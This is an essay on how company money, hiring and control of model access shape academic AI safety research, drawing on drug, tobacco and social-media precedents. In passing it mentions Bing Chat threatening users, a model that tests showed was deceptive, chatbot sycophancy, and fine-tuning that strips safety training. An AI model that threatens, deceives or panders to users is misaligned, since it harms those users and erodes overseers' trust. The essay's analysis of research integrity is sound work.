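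The share of academic AI researchers who leave for industry each year is small but has grown, from about 2.2 per cent around the start of the 2010s to about 3.4 per cent by the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it reached 6.6 per cent in 2021. Most of the increase among younger researchers came from moves to large, long-established firms, while moves to smaller or newer firms stayed flat after 2017.

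For these rates, Akcigit and colleagues count anyone who has published a paper and whose main job is at a university, which can include doctoral students with teaching or research posts. Some of the departures are therefore students who graduated and took a first job. "Industry" in their data means every employer outside higher education, so a researcher who left Berkeley for a non-profit such as METR would count as having gone to industry.

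The move to industry looks modest among professors alone. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* covers computing departments in 2025. Moves to industry made up only 7.5 per cent of the faculty losses they reported, compared with 39 per cent for retirement and 38 per cent for moves to other academic posts. The survey covers all of computing, so departures to industry could be more common in AI than these figures suggest.

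Departments had more trouble hiring. They filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they advertised, and the most common reason they gave for an unfilled post, at any rank, was that candidates had turned down their offers. Some of those candidates may have chosen a company and others a better university. Even so, universities probably lose more people to companies before they become professors than afterwards. If so, counting famous resignations will understate how much company jobs influence the field.

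### Second jobs, internships and fellowships

Some researchers work for a company without leaving their university. Akcigit and colleagues give the example of Yann LeCun, who cut back his work at New York University when he became the first head of Meta's AI research. The Vector Institute's faculty has included a vice president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. These arrangements keep students in contact with well-known scientists who might otherwise leave the university altogether. However, a student's supervisor may also have a second employer with views about what is worth studying.

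Akcigit and colleagues have the best figures on how common second jobs are among academic AI researchers. They found that 9.9 per cent held more than one job between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5 per cent did between 2017 and 2021. The share of their earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3 to 7.6 per cent over the same two periods, while the equivalent figures for scientists in general stayed flat or fell. These figures are undercounts because American payroll records do not capture consulting fees. But even if the real figure were twice as high, most academics in AI would have no second job.

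Many more professors have company ties when earlier stages of their careers are counted. When Abdalla and Abdalla added company-funded doctoral study, postdoctoral posts, internships and past jobs to their count of grants, the number of professors with a known tie rose from 77 to 125. So at least 48 professors with no recorded company grant had received company money in some other way, perhaps often before they became professors.

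Abdalla and Abdalla worry that people who repeatedly spend time around a company, in pleasant circumstances, come to see problems the way it does. They say they don't mean that a graduate fellowship will consciously bias someone ten years later, and a summer internship in 2009 is a poor reason to doubt a paper written today. Their worry is plausible, but their data can't test it, because they recorded who had ties and did not compare what those people went on to write.

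### How a hoped-for job can shape a thesis

Hoping to get a job at a company can also affect a researcher's work. Suppose a second-year doctoral student is choosing between two worthwhile safety projects. One would develop a cheaper way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and the other would measure how often a popular chatbot gives people harmful medical advice. The student would like to work for the company that makes the chatbot, and expects its researchers to notice the refusal method at a conference and perhaps use it. The student can't tell whether they would admire the medical study or find it embarrassing, and so chooses the refusal project because it seems less risky for getting hired. The supervisor, who wants the student to get a good job, agrees.

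If enough students reason this way, the field ends up with more work that companies find useful and less that they find awkward, even if nobody at the companies has done anything to cause this and every paper is honest.

There is good evidence that companies reward researchers for the right publications. ICLR publishes its referee reports on both accepted and rejected papers, which allowed Miserocchi and colleagues to compare accepted and rejected authors with similar referee scores and backgrounds. Their sample was 18,000 people who first submitted to the conference between 2017 and 2020. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big companies by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, whose chance of joining one of the conference's sponsors within three years rose by 10 points.

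Students can see this, so they have a clear incentive to write the kind of paper that gets into such conferences. It is less certain that they act on it. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who joined the big companies had been publishing faster before they moved, especially on AI. They point out that these researchers may have been working towards recruitment, or the companies may have been picking people who were already productive. They also looked at AI papers as a whole, so we can't tell from their results whether anyone avoided a topic that a company might dislike.

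The job market may also make students bolder. Someone with offers from three companies, a bank and a university has little to fear from offending one of them. Companies also hire people to find faults in their models, so a paper that exposes a serious flaw may help a student get hired. I would guess that the pressure is weak for technical criticism, which companies can use, and stronger for criticism of how a company behaves. It is probably also stronger for students who want to work on frontier models, because so few companies build them.

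### What comes back to universities

The usual reply to these worries is that people who move between universities and companies bring knowledge with them. This is a serious point in AI safety, where much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies. A professor who has spent two years at one of them will have a better idea of which risks are real and which published methods fail in practice. If universities refused to hire such people, their safety research would be more independent but probably worse.

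Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of researchers who left academia for industry were still there within five years, which suggests that a sizeable minority returned. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, 55 of the 414 new faculty hires with a reported source, or 13 per cent, came from industry, but most of them took teaching posts or other jobs off the tenure track. They can teach students what they know, but they are less likely to run a laboratory or have the protection of tenure if they criticise a former employer.

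When researchers leave universities for companies, much of what they learn is no longer made public. Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after moving to industry, AI researchers were publishing about 64 per cent fewer papers than similar people who had moved between universities, and had more than six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar gap using different data. After five years, people who had joined the six big companies published 57 per cent less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. They estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year as a result, but caution that this number would be too high if people had published unusually fast in order to get hired.

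Universities and companies both benefit from this exchange, but companies gain more. They get trained researchers and most of what those researchers go on to discover. Some of the researchers later return to universities, where they can share what their former employers allow them to discuss. The exchange may still be worthwhile for a safety group that would otherwise know very little about current models.

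### AI safety faculty

None of these studies measures AI safety faculty separately. The closest group is the 49 ethics authors at four universities in the Grey Hoodie data, but many academics who write about AI ethics do not work on alignment or dangerous abilities. The job figures cover either AI as a whole or all of computing.

Professors who work on AI safety may rely less on company grants than other AI professors do, because foundations have paid for a lot of academic safety research, including the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to launch. But their students may rely more on company jobs than other AI students do, because the frontier companies are among the main places that pay people to do this work. There are probably few enough professors specialising in AI safety that someone could ask all of them how much company money they received, in which years, and where their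 last few students went.

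## How can company funding bias research when nobody cheats?

A company can change what a field believes without altering any results, by influencing which studies researchers run, which ones they publish and whose work attracts attention. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. A company may publish only its welcome findings (selective publishing) or favour study designs that tend to produce them (design bias). It may fund honest researchers whose methods or topics already suit it (industrial selection), or fund sound research on other causes of a harm (industrial distraction). The paper argues from examples and does not measure how common these practices are. Few of the examples come from AI, so each mechanism needs checking separately in AI research.

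### Selective publishing

Suppose a company tests ten measures against hate speech, none of which works, and each test has a 1 in 20 chance of making a useless measure look effective. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If one does, and the company publishes only that test, readers see a real, honestly analysed experiment that points to the wrong conclusion.

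Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that something like this happened at Facebook. In 2023, its employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts at once. The company had acted during the protests of 2020, when hate speech rose and then fell on every platform, so it might have fallen on Facebook without the bans. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on a measure that failed, and they guess, reasonably, that the company probably did not succeed at the first attempt.

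Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company hid research on risks to children who use its apps and virtual-reality headsets. Meta says that any deletions were to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, this was much more serious than selective publishing.

There are AI cases too. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them, according to Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Leaked documents show Google's public relations staff telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone", as Abdalla and Abdalla report. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add the case of Timnit Gebru, whom, on their account, Google fired for refusing to retract a paper on the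 problems of large language models. (Google described the departure as a resignation.)

All three cases concern a company's own staff or products, not a university researcher with a company grant. But a company can also selectively promote university research it didn't fund. Tobacco companies widely shared independent studies that had, by chance, found no link between smoking and disease. The scientists had done nothing wrong and may not have known that the companies were sharing their work.

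### Design bias

Every study involves choices about what to measure, for how long, and how strong a result must be before it counts. In a 2010 study of Facebook and well-being, the company's researchers counted a benefit as significant if p was below 0.1, meaning that a result at least that strong would turn up less than one time in ten if there were no real effect. A decade later, Meta and a group of academics studied what happened when people left the platform before the 2020 American election. They found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they reported no significant effect.

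Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a fair point about consistency: the same result would have passed the test Meta used for benefits. However, correcting for the number of outcomes tested was good practice, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find something by chance, and the two studies had different authors. The comparison is better evidence that the choice of threshold affects a study's conclusions than that Meta chose thresholds to suit itself.

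The length of a study can matter even more. In many experiments on social media, researchers ask people to give it up for a few weeks, partly because it is hard to find anyone who has never used it. If a platform makes people depressed or extreme over several years, a few weeks away may not undo the damage. An honest experiment of this kind could find no effect even if the platform does great harm.

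In AI, the closest equivalent is the choice of benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A company could report steady progress on such a test because its models were getting more capable. They also note that developers can fairly easily train a model not to voice open prejudice, but that subtler prejudice tends to remain. Such a model would do well on a test for open prejudice despite the prejudice that remained. These examples show how design bias could arise in AI safety, but not that any sponsor has chosen a test because it was lenient.

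Vendors have funded prominent experiments on a different subject, programmer productivity. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted software development, calls GitHub's trials of its coding assistant, Copilot, methodologically rigorous. It still relies on independently funded work where it can, and advises readers to consider the funding when weighing the vendors' findings. That precaution seems sensible, but it does not show that the trials were wrong.

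### Industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) bases its account of industrial selection on a medical disaster of the 1980s. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia. In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs might prevent the attacks. He also warned that the drugs could make an arrhythmia worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. The Harvard group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died.

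Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia, which took days or weeks to measure, while measuring survival took years and cost far more. Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers organised a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring the prevention of cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave the talks on how to measure whether the drugs worked.

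In the early 1980s arrhythmia suppression became the field's usual measure, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial that counted deaths, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), reported that the drugs greatly increased a patient's chance of dying. By one estimate they had caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had used the same methods before working with the companies, and many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in CAST. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to corrupt anyone. But the companies cancelled their contracts with Winkle, who had identified potentially deadly side effects and begun more rigorous studies. The companies may simply have been choosing a different partner, but colleagues who heard about it could have learned that researchers who did rigorous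 studies lost their funding. It can therefore be hard for outsiders to tell whether companies are selecting researchers or pressuring them.

#### The simulation

Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers to check that selection could mislead a field by itself. Each researcher must choose between giving a drug, which really succeeds 45 per cent of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In each round, a researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option currently looks better. The researchers then use their own and their colleagues' results to revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because their methods differ, each researcher measures success rates somewhat above or below the true ones.

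In each round there is also a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone still in the field, and busy researchers are more likely to be the model:

*chance of copying a researcher = that researcher's trials ÷ all remaining researchers' trials*

The company gives extra trials to anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin (3 percentage points in one set of runs). The money doesn't change what the recipients believe or how they work.

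Even so, funding made the community less likely to reach the right answer. Funding an extra 20 trials per round, about a quarter more than the average researcher runs, was enough to reduce that chance, and funding an extra 100 reduced it further. If everyone used the same method, the money made no difference, because the company could not select researchers by their method. Large differences in method could also lead the community to the wrong answer without any company funding.

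The simulated researchers can't ask whether a colleague's method is good, and they never change their own. Real researchers often argue about methods, and some of them eventually ran CAST. The simulation therefore shows that selection can mislead an honest field, but not how often it does.

#### A worked example

Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. When several groups of labs study the same product:

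*share of studies finding harm = sum of (labs × studies per lab × detection rate) ÷ sum of (labs × studies per lab)*

In an invented example, 100 labs each publish one study a year. Fifty use method A, which finds harm 60 per cent of the time, and fifty use method B, which finds it 20 per cent of the time. A company then pays the method B labs enough to triple their output. Those labs train more students and win more posts, until they make up 75 of the 100 labs.

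| Stage | Method A labs | Method B labs | All studies | Studies finding harm | Share finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding | 50, with 1 study each | 50, with 1 study each | 100 | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40% |
| After funding | 50, with 1 study each | 50, with 3 studies each | 200 | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30% |
| After hiring | 25, with 1 study each | 75, with 3 studies each | 250 | 15 + 45 = 60 | 24% |

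The share of studies finding harm falls from 40 to 24 per cent, even though nobody has altered a result and the number of such studies rises from 40 to 60. After its first year of funding, the company could truthfully say that it had paid for 100 extra studies and that 20 of them had found harm.

However much the company spends, the share of studies that find harm cannot fall below 20 per cent, because method B finds harm that often. A careful reader can avoid being misled by looking at each method separately, since both find harm exactly as often as before. The funding misleads people who count studies or ask what most experts in the field think.

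The formula does not show which method is right. If the product is harmless, method A has been producing false positives and the company's money has made the literature more accurate. To find out, someone has to test the methods themselves, as CAST did.

Public funding can make the bias worse. Suppose that after the company has tripled the method B labs' output, but before any change in hiring, a public agency funds another 100 studies. If it backs the most productive labs, all the money goes to the method B labs and the share of studies finding harm drops from 30 to about 27 per cent. If it ignores company-funded work when it judges productivity, all the labs look equal, each gets one more study, and the share rises to 33 per cent. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations. In the arrhythmia case, many of the industry-funded researchers also had grants from the National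 Institutes of Health.

Industrial selection could plausibly happen in AI safety, where researchers disagree about methods, their careers depend on publishing, and companies can choose whom to fund. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded AI papers tend to attract more citations than other papers, which could help a favoured method spread. But industrial selection is still only an analogy here, because there is no good evidence that AI companies favour safety researchers whose tests find fewer problems. Someone could look for that evidence by sorting safety labs by method, recording how often each method finds a problem, and seeing which labs grew after receiving company money.

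### Industrial distraction

Coca-Cola has spent decades funding and publicising research on the health benefits of exercise. It paid for the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. Exercise is good for people, and the scientists who warned about this campaign did not accuse anyone of fraud. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) explain how such research can mislead even a perfectly rational reader.

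In an example from O'Connor and Freeborn, someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that sugary drinks lead to obesity and a 40 per cent chance that inactivity does. On learning that obesity has increased, this person should become more confident in both explanations, raising the figures to 77 and 52 per cent. Good research then proves that inactivity is a cause. Since inactivity now accounts for some of the increase, the person has less reason to blame sugary drinks and should lower that figure to 63 per cent.

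The reader has reasoned correctly from true information, but the company chose which information to promote. The reader has heard much more about exercise than about sugar, and so becomes too confident that sugar is harmless. The exercise studies would be less misleading if someone had promoted the sugar studies equally hard.

The tobacco industry did this on a much larger scale. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. Their research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, said in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of its money funded work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. Lawyers usually chose the projects and refused proposals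 that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They also looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

Much of the research that tobacco companies funded on other causes of lung cancer was good, and some of those causes, including asbestos, were real. But the companies had privately accepted the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer while casting doubt on it in public, so tobacco is not a pure example of bias without cheating.

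Industries sometimes draw attention away from their own products by funding research on each other's. Sugar companies funded research on dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. Similarly, in technology, when the Campaign for Accountability criticised Google, the company questioned its work because Oracle, a rival, had funded it. Google was presumably right to be suspicious, but the same reasoning applies to research that Google funds.

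Facebook research held users more responsible than the company's algorithm for political polarisation, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues see as a distraction. They also mention research, funded or assisted by Google, Facebook and Twitter, on nudging users not to share bad content. They give no example from AI, but a chatbot company could similarly fund studies of lonely users but not of the design features that keep those users talking. Those studies might well help people, which would make it awkward to object to them.

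### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Researchers have measured the effects of sponsorship most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 37 per cent) and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19 to 51 per cent). For example, if half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, 67 per cent of the sponsored ones would.

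The evidence on reported harms came from four papers and was too limited to be useful. The true figure could have been anywhere from 36 per cent lower in sponsored studies to nearly three times as high.

Standard checks for bias did not explain the favourable results. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding (concealing who received which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing plans for randomised trials, still cites Cochrane's figure for favourable conclusions.

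Company-funded trials may report better results because companies sponsor drugs that are more likely to work. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by drawing on studies that compared similar trials. Across 2,725 trials, the estimated benefits were about 5 per cent larger with commercial funding, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the interval ran from 15 per cent larger to 6 per cent smaller. In the studies that assessed whether the funder could have influenced the trial, trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated benefits by 12 per cent on average.

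A larger project by many of the same researchers has assembled 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports the project's preliminary estimate that commercially funded trials exaggerate benefits by about 10 per cent. The estimate uses about a fifth of the data and does not come from the project's main analysis, and 35 per cent of the trials did not report who had paid for them.

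Some researchers doubt that funding bias exists as a separate problem. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or found compelling evidence of a systematic error in the sponsor's favour. The careful comparisons partly support this view, since they find an average effect that is small and uncertain. But the arrhythmia case suggests one mechanism, which is measuring a convenient substitute for the outcome that matters to patients.

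*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, a survey of trials from 2013 to 2015, found more favourable results in trials with for-profit funding. In trials that measured patients' actual health, the odds ratio for a favourable outcome (above 1 favours the treatment) was 1.50 with for-profit funding and 1.27 in each of the other two funding groups. In trials that used substitute measures, it was 3.72 with for-profit funding, against 1.57 and 1.62 in the others. The trials tested different treatments, so funding may not have caused the gap.

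Comparing similar trials can miss industrial selection altogether. By the mid-1980s, researchers with and without company money were judging arrhythmia drugs by the same misleading measure. Someone comparing the two groups' results might have found that they agreed and concluded that funding made no difference. The medical evidence is therefore better for detecting a sponsor's influence on individual trials than its influence on how a whole field works.

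### How far the comparison with AI holds

Much of the case for worrying about company money in AI rests on these older examples. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, cites drug trials and a study of nutrition research to explain why such conflicts matter. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that their comparison with tobacco is imperfect. One of their reasons for using it was to "leverage the negative gut reaction" people have to tobacco money, but that reaction isn't evidence about AI.

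AI companies are much more open about the dangers of their products than tobacco companies were. OpenAI scrapped a planned model after tests showed it was deceptive, and a co-founder of Anthropic has publicised the view that alignment research is not on track. Outright denial is therefore a poor model for AI, but industrial selection does not depend on denial. A company can be frank about dangerous capabilities and still prefer not to fund research on, say, whether its chatbot makes people dependent. Some warnings may even help it attract customers, because they make its models sound powerful.

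Companies fund some of their likely critics as well. Amazon, for example, joined the US National Science Foundation in sponsoring a $20 million programme on fairness in AI. Such funding does not prove good intentions, as the tobacco industry's record shows. In a 1990 product liability trial, defence lawyers gave jurors a list of the universities and medical schools the industry had supported. Google has advertised how many papers on responsible AI it releases each year, but readers can learn little from the count about whether any of them caused trouble for the company. A better test would be whether a company renews a grant after the recipient publishes something damaging to it.

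The biggest difference between AI companies and cigarette makers is that AI companies need safety methods that work. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files will lose customers, so its developer has good reason to fund honest research on preventing that. Cigarette makers had no comparable need, because they could not make a safe cigarette. This is a strong argument for trusting company-funded research on failures that customers notice, but a weaker one for research on harms that fall on other people, appear slowly, or come from features that make money.

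Drug companies are a closer comparison to AI companies than tobacco companies are, since they also need products that work. That need did not prevent the arrhythmia disaster. Many of the patients already had heart disease, so doctors could easily have blamed their deaths on the disease. It took a trial with a comparison group to show that the drugs were killing people.

The tobacco industry also repeatedly called for more research before anyone acted. Casper and colleagues see a resemblance in a 2024 article by 17 authors that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. They found that five of the authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties. But asking for evidence is often reasonable, and Casper and colleagues say that those who do so in AI are a diverse group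 and often disagree.

If company money lowered the quality of AI research in general, the effect might show up in how well papers document their experiments. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For the empirical papers, it recorded seven details that help others repeat an experiment, such as whether the authors shared their code and described their hardware. It compared papers by academics alone with papers that had at least one author from industry.

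Academic papers did better in most of these comparisons until 2017, and papers with industry authors have done better since 2018. Over the whole period, industry led in 200 comparisons and academia in 177, with one tie. A gap that small could be due to chance. The comparisons record only which group was ahead, so a lead of one percentage point counts as much as a lead of 30. They also don't fully separate companies from universities, because a professor's paper with one co-author at Google counts as an industry paper.

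Still, the result counts against the assumption that company research is shoddier. Coakley and colleagues suggest that selective publishing may partly explain it. The share of papers with industry authors has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and companies may now publish mainly work that they can share without losing a competitive advantage. If so, published company papers are well documented partly because companies withhold commercially sensitive work.

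Good documentation also does not show that a study measured the right thing. Anyone who carefully repeated the arrhythmia trials of the early 1980s would probably also have found that the drugs suppressed arrhythmias.

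## What does it cost to depend on companies for models, data and computing power?

A professor who has never taken company money may still need a company's permission to do safety research, because only the developer of a closed model can let outsiders look inside it, and only the developer has the records of how people use it. Some questions therefore go unanswered because nobody outside has the means to answer them, and others may because researchers who need a company's help do not want to annoy it.

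### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what outsiders can learn from different kinds of access. As far as the public knew at the time, companies that volunteered for outside audits gave auditors little more than black-box access, which let them send a model prompts and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a prompt). The paper also proposes the term "outside-the-box" access for access to training data, documentation and internal test results.

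It makes sense to treat fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, as a separate level of access. It has been counted as a white-box technique, but a company can offer it without showing anyone the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

| Level of access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Does this chatbot ever give dangerous medical advice? | Is there no prompt at all that would make it do so? |
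| Fine-tuning | How easily could someone undo the model's safety training? | What happens inside the model when it refuses a request? |
| Inspecting weights and internal activity | Does the model register a user's politics, so that it could pander to them? | How often does it pander to real users? |
| Seeing training and usage records | Which training data encouraged a bad habit, and how many users has it affected? | Would an attack that nobody has tried yet succeed? |

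Researchers who can only query a model can find failures but can't rule them out. If a researcher sends *n* randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 harmless answers, that is 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day could pass this test and still give 100,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation assumes that the prompts resemble real use, which an outsider can't check without usage records, and it doesn't cover attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random.

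Access through queries alone does have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least this black-box access, because it shows how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

Fine-tuning helps auditors because developers who try to train dangerous abilities out of a model often only hide them. Training on a small number of harmful examples can bring the abilities back, so an auditor who can fine-tune a model learns what a determined attacker could get from it. This applies to closed models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service.

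Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the value of looking inside a model. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to liberals and conservatives. An auditor who can only query the chatbot has to look for signs of pandering in its answers. If the auditor can also see the model's internal activations, they can train a simple classifier to predict each user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't representing the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to suit them. This is stronger evidence than any number of reassuring answers, although the methods are imperfect and the classifier may just be bad.

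Researchers who searched widely used public training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Only the developer can search a closed model's training data. Strauss and colleagues list other information that companies have and independent researchers lack, including users' conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal test results. They say this makes it nearly impossible to verify safety claims independently. Anyone can test claims about how a public chatbot answers questions, so their conclusion is too strong for those, but it is fair for claims about how often the chatbot harms people.

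### What companies offer academics now

Companies mostly offer academics help with paying for model queries. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared the public terms of ten schemes that offered researchers AI models or computing power in September 2026. OpenAI ran two and Anthropic four, and these six gave out user accounts, model credits, or both.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a scheme that offers free credits for work on safety and alignment topics "that we consider high priority". The scheme excludes nonpublic and experimental models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites work on the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society, and OpenAI is especially interested in supporting researchers with little money. Anyone can pay to use these companies' public models without applying, so the companies' choice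 of topics most influences researchers who can't afford to pay.

Six of the ten schemes did not state in their terms how long access would last, which is a problem for a doctoral student planning several years of work. Seven reported no measure of whether anyone had used the access or what resulted. Lavinda had expected many hidden requirements for a researcher's university to meet, but found only three across all ten schemes. Lavinda classified the terms using AI models in two separate passes, which agreed about duration but often disagreed on questions that needed more interpretation.

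Universities can also delay access to company tools. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace from an AI company and, as university policy required, asked the IT department whether students could use it with public data. After 18 days, the only response was an automated ticket. One request at one university doesn't show how common such delays are, but a company would have counted those 25 seats as access for academics.

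Even the outside testers whom companies invite to look for dangerous capabilities can usually do little more than query the model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They sometimes also see the model's written reasoning, and they tend to have days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's embedded assessors should see much more.

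### How access becomes leverage

A company that controls access can influence research without funding it, most visibly through its terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included getting around a model's safeguards. Safety researchers do this deliberately in red-teaming, where they attack a system to find its weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit such work.

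Other clauses affect social scientists. Anthropic barred customers from building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had to review and approve national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting a review. Psychologists who deceive volunteers in experiments, with an ethics committee's approval, could not be sure whether rules against deceptive techniques applied to them. Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview researchers, so it isn't clear how many projects these clauses have stopped or how often companies enforce them against academics.

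A company can enforce its terms by closing an account, which could end a study halfway through. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* answers a question from someone who thinks their research got them banned by saying that OpenAI supports responsible safety research but that researchers must still follow its usage policies. OpenAI also ties research credits to one account and one institution, so a postdoc who changes university has to apply again. This rule is probably for administrative convenience, but it lets OpenAI reconsider a researcher after seeing their earlier results.

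Some companies also want a say in what researchers publish. Strauss and colleagues describe academic partnerships as typically involving tightly limited access and corporate approval. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers have received instructions to redact findings. It doesn't estimate how many. (Contracts for research grants raise the same problem, and universities can negotiate those.)

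A company can avoid such disputes by choosing friendly researchers. Anthropic's *AI for Science Program Rules*, which cover a scheme for scientific research in general, let the company pick recipients "in its sole discretion". Most donors reserve the same right. But access can work like company grants in industrial selection, because a team with unusual access to a model can produce papers that its rivals can't. Outsiders can't tell whether a company favours friendly teams unless they know which applicants it rejected.

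Unannounced changes to a model cause problems for researchers even when nobody intends them to. Suppose one lab reports in March that a chatbot gave harmful advice in 8 per cent of test conversations, and in September another lab repeats the test and gets 3 per cent. The March lab may have made a mistake, or the company may have changed the model or the filters around it. If the March version is no longer available, outsiders can't find out which. The company can find out from its own records, and it can truthfully call the 8 per cent figure out of date. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outside evaluators to keep stable access to a model after the developer has replaced it.

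### The social media precedent

Social media researchers have more experience of depending on companies for access to data. In the mid-2010s most platforms gave academics extensive data through APIs, interfaces that let one program request information from another. Platforms cut back this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook also joined a new data-sharing programme for academics called Social Science One.

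The researchers who joined waited almost two years for the data, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that the data on users' political preferences left out nearly half of the users. They could not have checked this themselves, because there was no other source to compare with Facebook's data on shared links. Facebook cited privacy as its reason for restricting academics' access, yet it gave private companies less restricted data for free.

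Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the delay or the error was deliberate. A company with nothing to gain from a dataset may not assign enough people to prepare it. The effect on a doctoral student is much the same either way, since two years is a large part of a thesis and an error like this one can spoil the papers that come out of it. Other researchers suspected that Facebook had joined mainly for good publicity and to reduce political pressure. Even if they were right, Facebook could get those benefits just by announcing the programme, without providing the correct data that academics needed.

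Meta, Facebook's parent company, then worked with academics on a large study of the 2020 American election. The two academics who led the outside team already had ties to Meta. They could choose their colleagues, but only from people who had worked with the company through Social Science One. Every experimental design needed Meta's approval. The project's independent rapporteur, whose job was to observe how it was run, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

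The team tried to guard against interference by publishing its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Meta's website cited this as assurance that nobody had hidden any results. But one of the papers listed about three dozen departures from its plan, and a more serious departure became known only later. During the experiments, Meta had 63 temporary measures in place that reduced harmful content on the platform. The published papers didn't mention these measures, so the journals' reviewers couldn't take them into account.

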